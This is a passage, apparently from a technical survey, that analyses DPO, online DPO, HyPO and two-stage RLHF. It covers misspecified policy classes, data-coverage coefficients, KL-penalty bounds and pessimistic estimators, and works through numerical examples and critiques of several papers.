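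In a test more directly relevant to misspecification, the researchers froze parts of the networks, which shrinks the policy class. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was significant when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter within it, as one would expect if AuxDPO corrects for a class that is too small. However, the results tables include no two-stage method, so they don't show that AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF. AuxDPO's extra variables for each example could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

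### Comparing fresh pairs from the current policy

Collecting different comparisons also changes the weights in DPO's projection. In online DPO, the current policy generates both responses, annotators compare them, and the DPO loss on these new labels updates the policy. As training continues, the data concentrate on responses the policy is likely to give.

To see why this might help, write $\Delta r^*$ for the true reward difference between two responses $y$ and $y'$, and $\Delta\hat r$ for the implicit one. The gradient of the KL-penalized objective is

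$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y')}\Big].$$

A DPO step has the same form, except that $\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$ replaces $\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r$, and the pairs come from the dataset. When $\Delta r^*$ and $\Delta\hat r$ are close, the first expression is about $\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$ times the second. Drawing pairs with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)\pi_\theta(y')/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r)$ cancels this factor, which is the idea behind the PILAF sampler. With this sampling, online DPO approximately performs gradient ascent on the objective that the second stage of RLHF maximizes. Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues makes this precise, with an error that grows with the size of the rewards and with the mismatch between $\Delta r^*$ and $\Delta\hat r$. The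 mismatch can shrink to zero during training only if the policy class is right.

**A case where online DPO does better.** Proposition 7 states that online DPO can beat both two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes match but are both wrong. The example again uses the one-parameter class, with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C, $\beta=1$, and $\theta$ limited to between −2 and 2. Shi and colleagues solved it numerically, but it can be worked out by hand. Ordinary DPO compares all pairs equally often. The comparisons of B with C pull $\theta$ down because B has the higher reward, and training settles at $\theta\approx0.76$ with a value of 15.6. Two-stage RLHF with the matching reward class gives the same policy. Online DPO draws fresh pairs during training, and B becomes rare in them as $\theta$ rises, so the comparisons of B with C have less effect. Training continues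 to the limit of $\theta=2$, where the value is 20.3.

This advantage comes from the additional data, because Proposition 7 compares a method that keeps collecting labels with one that stops after the first batch. Since the reward and policy classes match, a two-stage method that refitted its reward on the same fresh comparisons would have the same advantage.

Drawing pairs from the current policy also helps in Gopalan and colleagues' example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, online DPO settles on a policy that picks B 98 percent of the time, like the two-stage optimum. As B becomes common and A rare, most informative comparisons are between B and C.

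Proposition 4 concerns a correct reward class and a policy class that is too small. Shi and colleagues give an example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta=1$ and the same limits on $\theta$. Two-stage RLHF moves to $\theta=2$ or $\theta=-2$ and reaches a value of 9.93. Ordinary DPO stays at the reference policy, which has a value of 8. Online DPO also stays there, even with the PILAF sampler.

The reason is that preferences saturate. A reward difference of 12 means that annotators choose A over C 99.9994 percent of the time, and doubling the reward would barely change the labels. Let A and B have reward $r$ and C have reward 0, and expand both gradients around the reference policy. The true objective pushes the policy away from the reference when

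$$r>3\beta,$$

but online DPO does so only when

$$\tanh(r/2)>1.5\beta.$$

The two conditions agree for small rewards, since $\tanh(r/2)\approx r/2$. But $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, so at $\beta=1$ online DPO returns to the reference after any small move, no matter how large the reward is.

The original example for Proposition 3, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, is on the other side of this boundary. There $\tanh(0.5)=0.46$ exceeds 0.15, so the reference policy is unstable. Once sampling noise slightly favours A or B, online DPO keeps moving in that direction and ends near the two-stage optimum, with a value of 0.890 instead of 0.667. Proposition 4 therefore shows only that online DPO can fail when the policy class is too small. In these examples, it fails when preferences are nearly unanimous and the KL penalty is still strong enough to matter.

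## Does DPO need data that cover every response?

If the policy is log-linear, DPO needs comparisons that cover directions in feature space rather than every response. The two-stage method needs the same coverage when both methods share the same features. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that DPO needs more coverage. They prove that DPO can fail completely when the data miss some responses, while the two-stage method keeps a guarantee. However, they limit the size of the reward model's scores but not of DPO's implicit reward.

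### Two definitions of coverage

Song and colleagues allow the policy to be any distribution over responses, and they assume that annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy. They measure coverage by how much more likely a response is under some policy than under the reference. Global coverage means that one constant limits this ratio for every policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi.$$

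One of these policies always gives the response that is least likely under the reference, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 1 divided by the lowest reference probability. For three equally likely responses, it equals 3. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{249}$ possible texts of 53 tokens, the maximum length in the paper's summarization experiments. At least one of them has a probability of about $10^{-249}$ or less, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{249}$.

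KL-ball coverage, which Zhao and colleagues also used, requires the limit only for policies near the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ with }\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon.$$

This covers fewer policies, so $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

### A good fit with a value of minus infinity

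In the earlier example, 70 percent of annotators prefer the first response to the second, and $\beta=0.5$. If we add a third response that the reference policy never gives, and the reference picks each of the other two half the time, the optimal policy picks the first response with probability 0.845, the second with probability 0.155 and the third never.

If we now multiply the first two probabilities by 0.98 and give the remaining 2 percent to the third response, the ratio between the first two stays the same, so the DPO loss does too. Their implicit rewards fall by only 0.01. But the KL divergence from the reference now contains the term $0.02\ln(0.02/0)$, which is infinite, so the policy's regularized value is minus infinity.

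Proposition 4.1 generalizes this example. Song and colleagues call a DPO policy accurate on the data if the mean squared error between its implicit reward, with the normalizer restored, and the true reward is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ under the reference policy. Whenever global coverage fails, some policy meets this condition but has a value of minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO, the squared-loss variant.

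The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty. Rewards are bounded, so a 2 percent chance of a bad response can lower the expected reward by at most 2 percent of the reward range. The loss is also infinite only when the reference probability is exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If the reference policy gave the third response with probability one in a million, and that response were as good as the second, the same policy would have a regularized gap of about 0.10.

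Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO can return such a policy. Proposition 4.1 shows that the loss doesn't rule the policy out, but not that training leads there. If each response has its own softmax score and training uses plain gradient descent from the reference policy, every comparison raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's and leaves the third response's score unchanged. The third response's probability then changes only because the normalizer does. From a uniform reference over all three responses, DPO lowers it from 0.333 to 0.266. If the reference instead gives the preferred response a probability of 10 percent and the third a probability near zero, the third response's probability rises by a factor of about 1.6, but no such factor can raise a probability of zero to 2 percent.

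### The guarantees for each method

When global coverage does hold, an accurate implicit reward is enough. Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{dpo}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big).$$

The proof bounds the gap by the average error in the reward difference between two responses, one drawn from the optimal policy and one from the DPO policy. Each response is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely under its own policy as under the reference policy, so the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most about $C_{\text{glo}}^2$. Taking the square root gives the bound. For small errors, the second-order argument used earlier would improve this to order $C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}/\beta$.

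Even with good coverage, DPO can fail if the policy class is too small. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO ended up worse than the reference policy even though $C_{\text{glo}}$ was only 3. The theorem doesn't apply there because no policy in the class has an accurate implicit reward.

For the two-stage method, Song and colleagues assume that every reward model in the class gives scores between $-R'$ and $R'$. Lemma 4.1 then limits how far the policy can move:

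$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the closed form gives $\log(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\hat r/\beta-\log Z$. By Jensen's inequality, $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference policy, so the divergence is at most the difference in average fitted reward between the two policies, divided by $\beta$. Theorem 4.2 bounds the regularized gap by $O(C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}})$, where $\varepsilon=2R'/\beta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the mean squared error of the fitted reward. Song and colleagues conclude that, because $C_\varepsilon\le C_{\text{glo}}$, this bound is never worse than DPO's and can be much better.

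It can't be much better if every response has positive reference probability. Consider a policy that gives the least likely response with probability $p$ and otherwise follows the reference. Its KL divergence is at most $p\ln C_{\text{glo}}$, and it raises the probability of that response by a factor of at least $p\,C_{\text{glo}}$. Choosing the largest $p$ that keeps the policy inside the KL ball gives

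$$C_\varepsilon\ge C_{\text{glo}}\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\ln C_{\text{glo}}}\Big).$$

With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ball has radius $\varepsilon=20$. Even if $C_{\text{glo}}=10^{249}$, $C_\varepsilon$ is at least 3.5 percent of it. The two coefficients differ greatly only when some response has zero reference probability, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ infinite.

The limit on rewards gives a better guarantee without the KL ball. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the closed form implies that no response becomes more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference. The same holds for the optimal policy if the true reward obeys the same limit. This factor can replace $C_\varepsilon$ in Theorem 4.2, which then needs no coverage assumption. At $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 485 million, far below $10^{247}$, but guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would still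 require the fitted reward to have a typical error of about $2\times10^{-10}$.

### Is it fair to cap only the reward model?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method can fail in the same way without the cap. If the fitted reward of the unseen response goes to infinity, the second stage puts all its probability there. They dismiss this as unrealistic because a neural network would have to output an unbounded score. But in the DPO counterexample, the implicit reward of the third response is $0.5\ln(0.02/0)$, which is also infinite.

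They justify treating the two methods differently by pointing out that engineers routinely clip or normalize reward scores before reinforcement learning, so the policy only receives bounded rewards. For DPO, they argue, no natural class of policies keeps the log-ratio to the reference bounded for every response. This is a fair point about language models, because clipping the score of a sampled text takes one line of code, while a cap on DPO's implicit reward would have to hold for every text the model could produce.

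The difference is in how easily engineers can impose a limit, though, not in how much either method learns from the labels. In their appendix, Song and colleagues restrict DPO to policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, and this restricted version gets the same guarantee as the two-stage method. A later result by Swamy and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with Song's, is consistent with this: the two methods give matching policies when they choose from matching classes, whatever the coverage, so they separate only when the classes differ.

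Later summaries sometimes overstate the separation. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) define partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and state that online methods need nothing more. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary two-stage RLHF does need more, because a KL penalty permits very large probability ratios (see the section on data that cover only one good policy). Raheja and Pochhi also attribute the separation to exploration, but in Song and colleagues' setting the two-stage method gets no new labels, so sampling more responses adds no information about what annotators prefer.

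### What remains for log-linear policies?

If both the policy and the reference are log-linear, with parameters of length at most $B$ and features of length at most 1, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\psi(x,y)-\log\frac{Z_\theta(x)}{Z_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x)},$$

where $Z_\theta(x)$ is the normalizer of $\pi_\theta$. The two parameter vectors differ by at most $2B$, so each term on the right is at most $2B$ in size, and the log-ratio lies between $-4B$ and $4B$. The KL divergence is then at most $4B$ and the penalty at most $4\beta B$, which is 4 at $\beta=0.1$ and $B=10$. The infinite-KL example can't occur. DPO's implicit reward now has a cap of its own, $4\beta B$, although the norm bound behind it is as much an assumption as $R'$ is.

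A finite probability ratio can still be useless in a bound, since $e^{40}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$. For linear models, what matters is whether the comparisons determine the reward differences between the responses a policy might give. Example 6.1 of Song and colleagues illustrates this well. One prompt has three responses with features

$$\phi(y_1)=(1,0),\qquad \phi(y_2)=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad \phi(y_3)=(0,1).$$

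The reference policy is uniform, and annotators compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. The feature difference between $y_2$ and $y_1$ is $(-\frac12,\frac12)$, and the difference between $y_3$ and $y_1$ is twice that. So if the comparisons show that $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by some amount, then under a linear reward $y_3$ is better than $y_1$ by twice that amount, and $y_3$ can be ranked without any comparisons that include it.

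The example is supposed to have $y_3$ as the best response, but the printed reward weights, $(10,1)$, give it a reward of 1 and make it the worst. Song and colleagues repeat the slip in the version published at NeurIPS 2024. With the weights swapped to $(1,10)$, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the claim is correct. At $\beta=1$ and with enough labels, DPO's policy is:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | DPO probability |
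|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, usually the loser | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| $y_2$, usually the winner | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| $y_3$, never compared | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

DPO makes both the usual winner and the usual loser less likely at every temperature. Researchers have often noticed that DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and Song and colleagues present this example as a case where the drop is desirable. The two-stage method with the same features returns the same policy.

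However, their coverage condition for the linear case needs a correction. It requires the features of the compared responses to span the whole space, which $(1,0)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12)$ do. If the third response had features $(0,0)$ instead, the condition would still hold, but the difference between $y_3$ and $y_1$ would be $(-1,0)$. This is not a multiple of $(-\frac12,\frac12)$, the difference between the compared responses, so the comparisons wouldn't determine how $y_3$ ranks. The condition has to use feature differences, as Nika and colleagues' coverage numbers $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ do.

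*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining coverage with the same feature covariance matrix as the Fisher information, which depends only on differences between responses. A data policy $\pi$ covers another policy $\pi'$ with coefficient $C$ if the matrix of $\pi'$ is at most $C$ times the matrix of $\pi$ in every direction. This coefficient is never larger than the highest probability ratio, and can be far smaller. Suppose the reference policy in Example 6.1 gave $y_3$ once in a million times and split the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability ratio could reach a million, but the coefficient would be at most 4 for every policy.

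When coverage is poor even in this sense, reward modelling doesn't help. Kim and colleagues construct a problem with a separate feature for each response, a nearly uniform optimal policy and a very uneven reference. Any estimator that uses only labelled pairs from the reference and returns a log-linear policy has a worst-case KL error of at least order $C/n$ once $n$ is large enough. With shared features, both DPO and the two-stage method are estimators of this kind. Kim and colleagues' remedy is online DPO, which changes the data but not how the learner fits them.

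### Simulations with unseen responses

Song and colleagues tested extrapolation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features spanned the feature space. These comparisons did not include the best response. Both methods still raised its probability, while the average log-probability of preferred responses fell, as in Example 6.1.

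They then removed the shared features, so that a comparison carried no information about other responses. Of 500 responses, 250 appeared in the data. The average probability of the other 250 rose during DPO training, even though nothing in the data indicated whether they were good. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent on separate softmax scores keeps the sum of the compared responses' scores constant. From a uniform start, their total weight can then only grow, so the unseen responses must become less likely. The rise must therefore come from the optimizer or the way the policy was parameterized. The simulation also did not include a two-stage method for comparison.

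### HyPO: adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' practical proposal is hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on labelled pairs and adds a direct penalty on the KL divergence from the reference:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each training step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses those responses to estimate the gradient of the penalty. They need neither labels nor a reward model, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of the responses under the two policies.

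The main experiment used two sizes of the Pythia language model and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments of 600 examples, and each result is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
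| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference. With the larger model, it also drifted less when training continued for five passes through the data. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 45 added 0.0045 to the loss, compared with a DPO loss of 0.69 at the start of training. The large effect of such a small penalty suggests that the DPO loss was nearly flat in some directions, which would happen if the comparisons carried little information about them.

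But DPO's drift was very different from the failure in Proposition 4.1. Both methods used $\beta=0.05$. At that temperature, Lemma 4.1 would allow a two-stage policy a divergence of 45 with scores capped at about $\pm1.1$, or 69 with scores capped at about $\pm1.7$, and both caps are ordinary. The experiment also didn't vary coverage, so it can't show that the penalty's benefit depends on coverage.

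In a second experiment, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0 percent before training, 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not explain all of the difference. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

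HyPO's win rate on TL;DR remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may generalize better, a possibility their coverage theory doesn't address. Swamy and colleagues later cited this gap as evidence that weak regularization towards the reference can't explain all of DPO's disadvantage.

### Which responses should the data contain?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the data must include good responses. They state in Theorem 4.1 that a DPO gradient step never changes the probability of a response that is absent from the comparisons. This can't be right in general. In Example 6.1, the absent response rises from 33 to 99 percent because it shares features with the others. Even when each response has a separate score, the normalizer changes the absent response's probability, as in the fall from 0.333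 to 0.266 above.

Their Theorem 4.3 is more useful. If winners and losers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the unrestricted policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan and colleagues give this as a reason DPO and RLHF may produce very different policies when the Bradley–Terry model fails. But an unrestricted reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, and RLHF's second stage would turn it into this same policy. For a response that never appears in the data, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is $0/0$ for both methods.

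The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a large reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality levels. On UltraFeedback, when the loser was always the worst response, improving the winner from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When the winner was always the best response, using a high-quality loser instead of the worst one lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6 percent. The pattern was similar on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, but weaker and less regular on other benchmarks.

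Much of this effect may come from imitating the best responses. Ordinary supervised training on those responses, without any losers, raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8 percent, almost as high as DPO's 36.5. Pan and colleagues also show that if the losers are samples from the current policy and $\beta$ is small, the gradient terms for the losers average out to nearly zero, and DPO reduces to supervised training on the winners plus a mild KL penalty.

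In the linear theory, good responses have no special role, because comparing two mediocre ones can reveal the same feature direction. The experiments suggest that actual language models extrapolate less reliably than the policy in Example 6.1, and that including strong responses is sensible. They don't show that DPO needs strong responses more than the two-stage method does, because Pan and colleagues didn't train a two-stage policy on the same datasets.

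## Can either method succeed when the data cover only one good policy?

Either method can succeed if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its reward estimates where comparisons are scarce. Plain maximum likelihood doesn't do this. When the reward model and the policy share the same features, it gives two-stage RLHF and DPO the same policy, so both fail on the same datasets. The KL penalty offers some protection, but at low temperatures it may not be enough without an enormous number of comparisons.

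### Measuring coverage of one policy

The simplest measure is a density ratio. If annotators compare responses drawn from the reference policy, then

$$C^{\pi^*}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is small when the reference policy often produces whatever the good policy $\pi^*$ produces. Global coverage requires a similar limit for every policy.

For linear rewards, the coefficient of Zhu and colleagues uses the matrix $\Sigma$ of feature differences defined earlier:

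$$\Lambda(\pi^*)=\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\big)\big\|_2,$$

where $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of a policy and $v$ is a fixed baseline. Subtracting the same $v$ from all features changes no comparison, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

The earlier example with a worst-direction factor of 10 can be written with three responses, A, B and C, with features $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Of 1,000 comparisons, 990 are between A and B and 10 are between C and B. With B as the baseline, $\Lambda$ is about 1 for the policy that always picks A and 10 for the policy that always picks C. If A is the best response, the data cover the best policy well.

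The two measures can disagree, as in the earlier case of a response that nobody compared but whose features the data covered. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that neither kind of coefficient bounds the other up to a constant.

### Pessimism for linear rewards

In the example, suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for A and 0 for B and C. C then beats B at least seven times out of ten in about 17 percent of datasets. If C wins exactly seven, its maximum likelihood reward estimate is $\ln(7/3)=0.85$, while A's is close to 0.5. A greedy policy therefore picks C, whose true reward is 0.5 lower than A's.

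The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues avoids this in three steps:

1. **Build a confidence ellipsoid.** It contains every $\omega$ with $\|\omega-\hat\omega\|_\Sigma\le f$, where $f$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$. Here an approximate 95 percent region has $f=0.16$, which leaves A's reward uncertain by 0.16 and C's by 1.6.
2. **Compute a lower bound on each policy's value.** The worst reward in the ellipsoid gives
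$$\hat J_{\text{low}}(\pi)=\hat\omega^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)-f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big)\big\|_2.$$
This is 0.34 for A, 0 for B and about −0.7 for C.
3. **Choose the policy with the highest lower bound.** This is the policy that always picks A.

If the ellipsoid contains the true parameter, each policy's lower bound is at most its true value, so the chosen policy is worth at least $\hat J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$. That lower bound is at least the true value of $\pi^*$ minus $2f\Lambda(\pi^*)$, so the unregularized gap is at most $2f\Lambda(\pi^*)$, or 0.32 in the example. The bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about C. The same argument works with any comparison policy in place of $\pi^*$.

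Maximum likelihood can still fail with more data. Suppose C appears in only one comparison, however often annotators compare A with B. C wins that comparison half the time, and when it does, maximum likelihood raises C's reward to the highest value the class allows. If this limit is above 0.5, the greedy policy then picks C, so its expected loss stays near 0.25 for every large $n$. Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n>1$, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

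Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Their confidence set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum, and the learner picks the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. According to the abstract of a workshop version, *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a polynomial number of samples is enough to learn any target policy that the data cover. But Song and colleagues object that the algorithm is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. To address this difficulty, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* sets up a game between a policy and a reward model, which gives sample-complexity bounds without an explicit confidence set.

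### Is the KL penalty enough?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties keeping a policy close to the reference policy, as in InstructGPT, could serve as a form of pessimism. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for this. For example, a policy that gives one response 10 percent of the time can have a KL divergence of only 1.9 from the reference policy, even if the reference policy gives that response 485 million times less often.

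Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to prove the opposite. They fit a reward to preferences by maximum likelihood and return the optimal KL-regularized policy with no pessimism, which is exactly the two-stage method. Their Theorem 4 uses the limit that bounded rewards place on density ratios, which is $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1, to show that a regularized gap of $\varepsilon$ requires at most

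$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C_{\text{data}}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards. The rate $1/\varepsilon$ is the fast one. With $C_{\text{data}}$ and the last fraction set to 1, however, the bound is about 120 comparisons at $\beta=1$ and 79 billion at $\beta=0.1$.

The condition that Wu and colleagues describe as single-policy coverage uses a coefficient, $C_{\text{data}}$, that requires the data to cover the reference policy rather than the optimal one. They define $C_{\text{data}}$ with the dataset's observed frequencies, so it is infinite if any possible response is missing. If it is defined instead with the distribution that produced the pairs, and that distribution is the reference policy, it equals 1. Their simulations used $\beta=1$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is only about 2.7, so they couldn't reveal an exponential dependence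 on $1/\beta$. The simulations also tested online learning, with optimism as the alternative.

The exponential cost is not just an artefact of the proof. Keep the rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0, but let the reference policy give A and B about half the time each and C once in 20,000 responses. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy picks A almost always, so $C^{\pi^*}$ is about 2. A dataset of 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference contains C once on average. In about 20 percent of datasets, C appears and wins every comparison it is in. If fitted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, maximum likelihood then gives C a reward of 1 and A a reward of about 0.5. The learned odds of C against A are

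$$\frac{0.00005}{0.5}\,e^{(1-0.5)/0.05}\approx2.2,$$

so the policy picks C 69 percent of the time. Its regularized gap is 0.63, even though the data cover the optimal policy well and the reward model has a cap.

The same failure occurs at other temperatures if C's reference probability is proportional to $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. It occurs at sample sizes of about 70 at $\beta=0.1$, 10,000 at $\beta=0.05$ and 33 billion at $\beta=0.02$, while $C^{\pi^*}$ stays near 2. A bound for plain maximum likelihood that uses only $C^{\pi^*}$ to describe coverage must therefore grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. More generally, the exponent depends on the range of rewards divided by $\beta$, so a wider range causes the same problem at a higher temperature.

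This supports the conjecture of Song and colleagues for realistic sample sizes, but not in the limit of large $n$. The large-sample formula derived earlier weights each reward error by how much it matters under $\pi^*$, which picks C only about five times in a billion. Once $n$ is large enough for that formula to apply, C contributes about $0.002/n$ to the gap. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough for plain maximum likelihood eventually, but the number of samples required can be exponentially large.

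DPO returns the same policy as reward-model RLHF on each of these datasets if both methods use the same features and the same cap on rewards. Without a cap, DPO can do worse because its loss keeps falling as C's implicit reward rises.

### Fast rates with pessimism

Combining the KL penalty with pessimism removes the exponential factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (not the Zhao, Ye and colleagues of the two-round scheme) fit a reward to preferences by maximum likelihood, subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's reward, and use the result in the closed form. Their proof starts from the bound

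$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for some mixture of the estimated reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$. Under plain maximum likelihood, $\pi_\gamma$ may favour exactly the responses that $\hat r$ overrates, such as C above. This is why earlier proofs needed the data to cover many policies.

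With high probability, a pessimistic estimate has an error $X=\hat r-r^*$ that is never positive, apart from a harmless shift for each prompt. Moving from $r^*$ towards $\hat r$ then shifts probability away from the most underrated responses. The expected squared error changes at a rate proportional to the covariance of $X^2$ and $X$, which can't be positive when $X\le0$. We can therefore replace $\pi_\gamma$ with $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$.

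The resulting number of comparisons is of order $D^2_{\pi^*}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $N$ is now the covering number of the reward class. For linear rewards, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average over $\pi^*$ of

$$D^2(x,y)=\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^\top V^{-1}\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference policy's average feature vector and $V$ is the covariance around that average. In the last example, with a separate feature for each response, $D^2$ is about 20,000 for C but only 1 for A, so $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is about 1. (The printed definition for preferences needs a correction. It allows a different shift for each response, which makes $D^2$ zero everywhere. The shift must be the same for all responses to a prompt.)

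The lower bound for preferences shows that, for small $\varepsilon$, some problems require at least order $C^{\pi^*}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons from any learner. The number of comparisons needed for these problems therefore grows at least in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$, the coverage of the optimal policy.

Pessimism loosens the error bound when coverage is already good. If the reference policy is optimal and its features are well spread, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ equals $d$. Since $\log N$ is also about $d$, the pessimistic bound is of order $d^2/(\beta n)$, compared with the $d/(\beta n)$ derived earlier for plain maximum likelihood. The penalty has to allow for the errors of the whole reward class at every response, so it can lower rewards more than necessary.

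Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, remove this kind of looseness in a simpler problem, where the learner observes a noisy reward for each response instead of a preference and each response has a separate score. Their penalty depends only on how often a response appears. With $X$ prompts and $Y$ responses, the regularized gap is of order

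$$\min\left(\frac{XY\,C^{\pi^*}}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{XY\,C^{\pi^*}}{n}}\right),$$

and their lower bounds match this up to logarithms. The fast rate begins at $n=XYC^{\pi^*}/\beta^2$, which is 20,000 samples for one prompt with 100 responses, $C^{\pi^*}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$. They don't prove the corresponding result for preference labels.

The contrast is sharper when an agent makes several decisions in a row. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* studies tasks with $H$ steps in which the learner sees both rewards and state changes. Without pessimism, the bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which is about $6\times10^{47}$ for ten steps at $\beta=1$. Pessimism removes this factor and makes the dependence on $H$ polynomial. In the table, $X$ and $Y$ also stand for the numbers of states and actions in this problem.

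| Feedback | Learner | Policy the data must cover | Samples for a regularized gap of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Maximum likelihood (Wu and colleagues) | Reference | $e^{2/\beta}\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
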